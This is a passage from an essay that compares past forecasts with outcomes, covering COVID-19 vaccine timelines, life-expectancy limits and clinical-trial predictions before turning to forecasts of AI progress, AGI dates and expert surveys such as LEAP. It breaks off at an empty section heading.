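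As evidence came in, the forecasters raised their probability of wide distribution by April 2021 to 70% by September and 98% by December, according to UnHerd (2020). Their May forecast of 9% gets a Brier score of 0.83, September's gets 0.09, and December's is almost perfect. A single bad score doesn't prove much, but nearly all the published forecasts erred in the same direction, and the forecasters had much the same information.

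McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, scored the pooled COVID-19 vaccine forecasts of 10 scientists and 11 people from the top 1% of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In June 2020 the group gave an 80% chance that the first American or European approval would fall between November 2020 and August 2022, and it did. The group's median date for emergency approval in the United States was February 2021 in its August forecast and January 2021 in its September forecast, and approval came in December 2020. The group did worse on how well the vaccines would work, with a median forecast in August that a vaccine approved for emergency use would prevent 50% of cases. The first one prevented 95%.

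The pooled forecast was neither the best nor the worst on any question. Individual forecasters' scores were slightly better on average than the scientists', but McAndrew and colleagues had too few questions to rule out luck.

Some people got it right, including Saloni Dattani, then a PhD student and the writer of the UnHerd article. In August 2020 she argued that enough doses for 25 million Americans would probably be out around February 2021. She suspected that other forecasters had relied too much on experts who were trying to manage expectations, and on how long vaccines normally take. The Center for Global Development's interviewers had shown their experts past timelines and success rates and asked them to adjust from there. Starting from a base rate is usually sound, but these base rates came from vaccines developed in ordinary times.

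Most of McDonnell and colleagues' experts doubted that the first vaccines would end the pandemic by themselves, and on this point the pessimists were right. The vaccines sharply reduced severe illness, but protection against infection faded within months and new variants kept spreading.

### How the vaccines arrived so quickly

Much of the work was already done. Researchers had spent decades on mRNA, the genetic instructions that cells use to make proteins. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had also learned to hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose about nine weeks later. Dattani also pointed out that most patients cleared the virus. This suggested that a vaccine could prime the body to do the same,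 evidence that HIV researchers never had.

Companies then overlapped steps they normally take in sequence, starting large trials before the smaller ones had finished and building up manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The US government took on much of the financial risk by committing about $18 billion in research funding and advance orders.

High infection rates made the trials short. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and enrolled about 43,000 people. By mid-November 170 had fallen ill with COVID-19, 162 of them on placebo and eight on the vaccine. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine had prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). If infections had been a tenth as common, collecting 170 cases would have taken nearly three years instead of three and a half months. A trial would have been unworkable if governments had contained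 the virus, as Dattani noted in UnHerd while companies were still recruiting.

The endpoint also helped because researchers only had to see who developed symptoms and tested positive, usually within days of infection. HIV researchers in Thailand needed more than three years to record 125 infections because far fewer of their volunteers were exposed to the virus.

### Ceilings on life expectancy

In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel compared old predictions of the highest possible life expectancy with what happened. Women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure had risen by almost two and a half years per decade for 160 years, from 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. Experts kept predicting that the rise would stop, but Oeppen and Vaupel found that life expectancy passed the predicted limits an average of five years after publication. In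 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years, apparently unaware that life expectancy for non-Māori women in New Zealand was already higher.

Jay Olshansky, an American researcher on ageing, and two colleagues argued in 1990 that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to exceed 85. Japanese women passed 85 in 2002. But in 2024 Olshansky and other colleagues found that gains had slowed between 1990 and 2019 in nearly all of the longest-lived countries. Japanese women gained less than three years between 2000 and 2019, compared with the 4.6 they would have gained on Oeppen and Vaupel's trend. Olshansky's ceiling was too low, but so far he has been right about the slowdown. It could still end, as earlier slowdowns did.

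Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan relies on a similar trend. He argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so doubling it again would be on trend. But much of the earlier gain came from saving children. Surviving an infection may add 80 years to a baby's life but six to an 85-year-old's.

Gains in life expectancy are much harder to achieve at older ages. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the death rate at every age gives a 70-year-old the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and adds about eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 85 to 150 this way would take about eight successive halvings, cutting death rates to less than 1/250 of today's. Curing all cancer would add only about three years, because people saved from cancer soon face high risks from other diseases. Amodei's figure therefore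 depends on slowing ageing itself, which no treatment has yet done in people.

### Whether experts can predict trial results

Kimmelman's group has also spent years testing whether doctors and researchers can forecast clinical trials. In the largest study, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked 4,443 leaders of newly registered trials to predict how their own trials would go, and 740 replied. Oncologists predicted the results of trials in their own specialties in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues), as did specialists in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023).

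| Forecasters and event | Average forecast | Actual rate | Brier score (always saying 50% scores 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial leaders: trial meets its main goal (104 trials) | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Trial leaders: trial recruits enough patients (281 trials) | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Trial leaders: trial finishes on time (536 trials) | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |
| 137 oncologists: trial meets its main goal | 34% | 40% | 0.29 |
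| 148 breast and blood cancer specialists: trial meets its main goal (25 trials) | | | 0.21–0.22 |

The trial leaders were worst at forecasting dates. They thought their trials had a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. Their forecasts scored 0.52, where lower is better, while a forecast based only on how often other trials finish on time would have scored 0.14. Response rates were low, so the sample may not be typical, though the gap between the forecasts and the results is very large.

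The trial leaders had some idea which trials would succeed. When one trial met its goal and another didn't, they had given the successful one the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doussau and colleagues' specialists ranked the successful trial higher 70% to 73% of the time, and their forecasts scored better than always saying 50%. A short training course with feedback made no difference. The oncologists in the earlier study ranked the successful trial higher only 52% of the time.

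Other specialists did poorly too. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 neurology experts to forecast the results of three trials, and only 18% did better than a noncommittal forecast. In Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers gave repeats of published laboratory experiments a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with results found one. Researchers who knew most about the topic were less accurate than the others.

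Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023), in *Predicting clinical trial results*, reviewed five of these studies and concluded that individual experts are often uninformative, but their forecasts often contain a useful signal, especially when pooled. Trial results are also hard to predict because doctors run randomised trials when they are unsure whether a treatment works, which leaves out the easy cases.

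A simple formula using past success rates scored 0.19 on the oncologists' trials, well ahead of the oncologists. Optimists could take the experts' scores as a sign that an AI would not have to be very good to beat them, but an AI could beat them without improving on the formula.

### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

| | What researchers knew to attack | Time for a trial to give an answer | What counted as success |
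|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 1971 | Little, except in a few types | Usually years | A cure for about 200 diseases |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | The virus, but not how to protect people from it | Years | Preventing infection |
| HIV drugs, from 1984 | Enzymes the virus needs to copy itself | Weeks to months | Keeping patients alive on daily pills |
| Genome, 2000 | Many genes with tiny effects | Usually years | Cures for common diseases |
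| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | The spike protein | Months | Fewer people falling ill |

Funding doesn't explain very well why these cases turned out differently. Governments also spent heavily on cancer and HIV vaccines, and the spending produced plenty of research but not the promised results on schedule. Money made the biggest difference for COVID-19, because researchers already had a promising approach and could use the money to run the remaining steps at the same time.

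The definition of success explains part of the gap. HIV drugs don't cure anybody, but they count as a triumph because patients who take them can expect a nearly normal lifespan. By the same standard, many people with cancer are doing well. An expert in The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971* calls cure "a 1971 word" and prefers to talk about eliminating cancer as a threat to life, a goal that is also met when patients live with the disease under control. But the committee behind the 1969 advertisement clearly meant that cancer would almost disappear.

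Campaigners for research money and politicians announcing a success made most of the forecasts that were too optimistic. The COVID-19 forecasts came mostly from experts and forecasters answering a survey, who had less reason to promise anything. So it's hard to tell how much of the difference between the forecasts came from the diseases and how much from who made them.

Knowing what causes a disease doesn't guarantee a quick treatment, because researchers may still lack a tool to fix the problem. Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced sickle cell disease to an abnormal protein in 1949, but regulators didn't approve the first gene-editing treatment for it until 2023. Researchers found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and the first drug to correct the faulty protein arrived in 2012.

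Medical progress can be slow even when trials are quick. Patients with sepsis usually recover or die within weeks, so trials of sepsis drugs produce results quickly. Researchers have run many such trials since the 1980s and nearly all have failed. The FDA approved one drug, Xigris, in 2001, and its maker withdrew it ten years later after another trial found no benefit.

Progress can also come without much understanding of the disease. Lung cancer deaths fell because people stopped smoking, decades before doctors had good drugs for it. A 1971 forecast of cancer deaths based only on the state of laboratory research would have missed the largest single cause of the later decline.

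## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasts of AI have also been wrong in both directions, but the usual error has changed over time. One founder of the field expected machines to match people by 1980. In the 2020s, AI has often passed tests years before forecasters expected, while robots and job losses have mostly come later than predicted.

### Simon and Dreyfus

Herbert Simon helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic, in 1956. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

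A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, about 40 years after the forecast. The theorem took almost as long, until a program in 1996 proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Simon's broadest forecast was for 1980, but no machine could then reliably pick out a cup on a cluttered desk. He had generalised from logic and puzzles, where a program can search through well-defined moves. Seeing, talking and walking turned out to be much harder to program.

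The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was too sceptical about AI. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he compared AI to alchemy and pointed out that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost a game to a program written at MIT. He replied, fairly, that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. But in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he listed translation and the recognition of distorted patterns, both of which phones can now do, among the abilities he thought were beyond computers.

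Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't follow rules, so programmers could never write down the rules of a skill. This was a good criticism of the programs of his day, but it failed as a forecast because researchers changed their method. Neural networks now learn from examples without anybody writing the rules. Something similar happened after Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Within four months, a neural network had made one of the largest recorded gains on a mathematics test.

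### The date that stays twenty years away

In 2012 the AI risk researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were made in. Simon's forecast fits this pattern. A date 20 years away is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check it.

Some recent forecasts still put advanced AI more than two decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047, 24 years after the survey.

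Most prominent forecasts no longer place artificial general intelligence (AGI) decades away. Half of the 421 people who entered a forecasting contest at the start of 2025 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Demis Hassabis estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the website Metaculus moved from about 50 years away to about five.

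A forecaster who says "20 years" out of habit will still be saying it a decade later. Shane Legg of DeepMind, by contrast, has kept the same date since 2011, when he wrote that he expected AGI around 2028. That date was 17 years away then and is two years away now, so people will soon be able to check whether he was right.

### Contests with scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. One was MATH, a set of problems from American school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7% on it.

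| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the computer | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH score came from Google's Minerva model, which Google announced on the final day. Forecasters had expected AI to reach about 50% in mid-2025, three years later. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts surprisingly high. The only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecasts measured reliability against deliberate tampering.

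The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and 38 of their 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
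|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The superforecasters' median forecast for this had been 2035, and the experts' 2030. All of these scores rose because language models improved much faster than nearly everybody expected, so the four misses are closer to one error than to four independent ones.

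Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Both groups were too pessimistic about software and too optimistic about physical equipment.

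Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The forecasting record does not show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk that AI or anything else poses by 2100. Another question, due to be resolved in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

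By 2025, forecasters had learned to expect faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 contestants, most of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast for the top AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Contestants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

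The contestants' biggest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The contest's organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. The contestants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

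Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too cautious about revenue. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

### How the *AI 2027* group graded its own scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included many numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, so that they could check it later. They compare how far each measure has moved with how far it moved in the scenario over the same period. A measure that has moved half as far gets a pace of 0.5. They then divide the scenario's timeline, counted from publication, by the average pace. The scenario places explosive progress in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If the average pace is 0.65, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or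 late 2027 to mid-2029.

The figure of 0.65 comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February. Its clearest misses were:

- **SWE-bench Verified.** The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **OpenAI's value.** It reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
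- **Uplift.** The group decided that AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so its estimate for the end of the year was close to its original one for the beginning.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. Progress on the measure that matters most to the group, the time horizon on coding tasks, was either on pace or a third slower than forecast, depending on whether the graders used the curve the group's model produced or the one it had published, which contained a mistake.

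In August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. But they had dropped the older predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, so the two estimates are hard to compare. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, and they thought they would probably have heard if that had happened.

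Forecasters who grade themselves make many choices, even when they are honest about them. Seven of the group's 15 numerical predictions in February concerned computing power, and most of those were on pace. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The graders averaged by category instead, which gave a lower result. The written predictions leave more room for judgment. The graders judged that 2025's agents had, as predicted, "struggled to get widespread usage", without putting a number on "widespread". The scenario also has one company leading its rivals by three to nine months. The graders admitted that the real lead was nearer zero to two months, and a reader complained that they didn't say which company they thought was ahead.

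Outsiders judge the scenario more harshly. In it, AI can complete tasks by late 2026 that would take a person months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times too long for real research work inside the AI companies. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, which would take over two years at four months per doubling. The group had accepted that there might be a large gap between benchmarks and real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, but even if experts are ten times as fast, the error would still be at least tenfold.

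The *AI 2027* group gets some of its credibility from the accuracy of a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the story reads like a "basically reasonable history" of what followed. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*.

The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the following year. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment, rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fall far behind.

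### What company leaders said would happen by now

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve.

The first deadline in Amodei's forecast passed in September. That autumn, Google said that AI generated nearly half of its new code, and most companies were well below that. Amodei said in October that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. But *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts the share at Anthropic at 80% in mid-2026.

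Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date and, outside a few firms, far off on the share of code AI would write. He was still much closer than anyone who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers. His forecast covered only writing code, which is just part of a programmer's job.

Anthropic made a more important forecast in the same month, when it wrote in advice to the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It cited Amodei's essay, which had been much less definite about the date. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned Anthropic's description of powerful AI into a testable one and explained why its author doubted the date. The forecast period has a few months left.

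Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has given the most dates:

- In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, so by mid-2025.
- In spring 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single person in 2025, or within two years.
- In January 2026 he said by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Musk's last two forecasts were each for one or two years ahead. They fit the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala described, but over a much shorter period, which makes the pattern easier to notice. Musk could still be right eventually, but his earlier dates were a poor basis for planning.

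Sceptics have also made forecasts with dates. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the predictions of forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly that milestone. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

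The *AI 2027* group has published the most detailed record. In April 2025 its members thought 2027 was the single likeliest year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. These are the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given since:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
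| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (harder) | 2027 | 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. But eleven months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the original scenario.

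When Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later, Gary Marcus read the change as a concession. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025) that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Marcus may yet be right about 2027, but the agreement lasted only a few months before Kokotajlo moved his median earlier again. A forecaster's change of median is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, whichever direction it moves.

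Some people who expect rapid progress think forecasters have recently shortened their timelines too much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others have begun to treat it as the normal expectation. He also thinks they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because the AI companies had been describing the acceleration all along. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates many forecasters use, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

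The November revisions are based largely on one investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and the public can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, went furthest, saying there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Even most people who worry about such disasters think they are more likely to be a few years away.

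Forecasts should change when the evidence does, but these swings are a problem because people could predict them. Suppose somebody gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, and thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise that to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average is 40%, so the forecast is consistent. If they are nearly sure that the news will raise it to 60%, they should say nearly 60% today. FutureSearch's author makes this point, then admits he has a feeling about which way his own forecast will move next.

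The forecasters' views also swung together. When 15 forecasters all react to the same new model or report, their opinions aren't independent, so their agreement in April or November 2026 deserves less weight than agreement among 15 separate opinions would.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's ranges have held up better than their medians. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland could move his January 2030 median by two years in either direction and stay within his range, so his median is the least reliable part of his forecast to quote on its own.

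### Tests, revenue, jobs and robots

AI scored far higher on tests than forecasters expected in 2022 and close to what they expected in 2025, so forecasters seem to have corrected much of that error. They have been slower to correct their underestimates of AI companies' revenue and of AI's ability to do mathematical research. Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue of $110 billion a year in December 2026. By July, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion. Cotra also thought that at the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a leading mathematics journal would publish. By July an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

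AI revenue is awkward for sceptics, because customers rarely spend that much on something useless, but it is a poor guide to how many workers AI has replaced. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later the country had about 20 million more jobs. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines might be able to do, but many readers took the figure as a prediction of job losses. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way. AI learned to read many scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

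AI is also still poor at messy work that requires a long series of interactions with other people. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers struggle to run a real café and a real shop, where they handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between AI's performance on such work and on tidy, checkable tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

Progress on physical tasks has fallen furthest behind forecasts. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Its rival Waymo had been carrying paying passengers without drivers for years, but only in a limited number of cities. Simon, though badly wrong about 1980, had expected people to keep their advantage longest in jobs that need eyes,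 hands and legs in rough, irregular surroundings.

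## What surveys of experts expect

Most public AI forecasts come from company leaders and small forecasting groups. Surveys can show whether the wider field agrees with them, but the results depend on who replies and how the questions are worded. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has regularly surveyed a panel since June 2025. This survey is the most useful one for this dispute because the same people have forecast both AI and medicine.

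### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

Until then, the best-known evidence came from three surveys by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues. They wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences, asking some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others the same question about every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of each.

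| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those asked) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so experts should expect machines to be able to do every occupation at about the same time as every task. In 2023, their forecast for occupations was 69 years later. Perhaps people think of more obstacles when they picture a whole job, such as a surgeon's, than when they picture tasks in general. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents implied later dates when asked how likely a milestone was within a set period, such as 20 years, than when asked for the year by which it was 50% likely.

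The date by which researchers expected AI to do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. The 2023 survey also covered six conferences instead of two, so some of the change could reflect who replied, but a shift that large suggests that the new language models surprised many AI researchers. They were also too cautious about mathematics. In 2016 they expected it to take about 43 years for AI to routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

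About four in five of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply. In 2016 the respondents had less experience and fewer citations than the rest, and such researchers tended to expect human-level machines sooner. If everyone had replied, the forecast date would probably have been somewhat later, and so even further from what has happened in mathematics.

### Who is on the panel

The institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to avoid such problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The organisers plan to question the same people for at least three years, which makes it easier to tell a change of opinion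 from a change of respondents.

The panel's organisers did not recruit doctors or drug developers as a group, so its medical forecasts come mostly from people who know AI better than medicine.

The organisers drew up lists of about 4,000 suitable experts, and 280 people from those lists (7%) completed at least one survey. They also accepted recommendations from people they had invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

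Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, and the main results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the organisers know about. If people who think AI is overrated tend to ignore invitations from AI forecasting projects, adjusting for age and employer won't reveal it.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The organisers score probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, they usually ask for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and charge a penalty for each:

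- *q* × (*y* − *x*) if the outcome *y* is above the forecast *x*
- (1 − *q*) × (*x* − *y*) if it is below

Here *q* is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Suppose an expert's 25th percentile is 10. If the outcome is 6, the penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3, and if the outcome is 14, the penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The expert therefore expects the best score from naming a number that they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below.

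Nobody can score the forecasts for 2040 yet. The organisers hope to identify the forecasters who are accurate over the next few years and see what they expect for later years, although their 2022 tournament found almost no link between short-range accuracy and views about the risks by 2100.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first survey, the organisers described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI can shrink years of research into days or weeks and design cancer cures for individual patients. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

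The organisers had asked the experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that the rapid scenario would not happen, just as someone can expect a party to win 23% of the vote and be certain that it will lose the election. Critics pointed this out, and the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The probabilities that most readers want can't be calculated from these answers.

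The slow scenario already looks too slow, at least for coding. In November, METR measured 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that AI had about even odds of completing tasks that take people that long. However, those tasks were more clearly defined than most freelance jobs.

Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, has a separate complaint about the institute's reporting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will match them at forecasting, and says the full report is more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

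### What the panel expected in mathematics

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives 277 experts' answers to its second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and was about AI in science. One topic was the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The typical expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

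Those figures hide a lot of disagreement. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. They explained their answers in writing:

| | Experts who gave high chances | Experts who gave low chances |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind was a year or a year and a half from solving one | The Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems |
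| Test results | AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Olympiad problems take an afternoon and use known techniques |
| What a solution needs | Better versions of current models, proof-checking software and human partners | New concepts, and perhaps a new kind of AI |
| Past record | AI changes the odds | One problem solved in 25 years |
| Prize rules | Any real help from AI should count | Two years must pass after publication |

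Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP paper, took both sides' points seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he started with the Clay Institute's rules, which count a problem as solved only after someone has published the solution in a suitable outlet, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. He therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He raised this to 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because he gave some weight to what Hassabis had said.

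### What happened to the mathematics forecast

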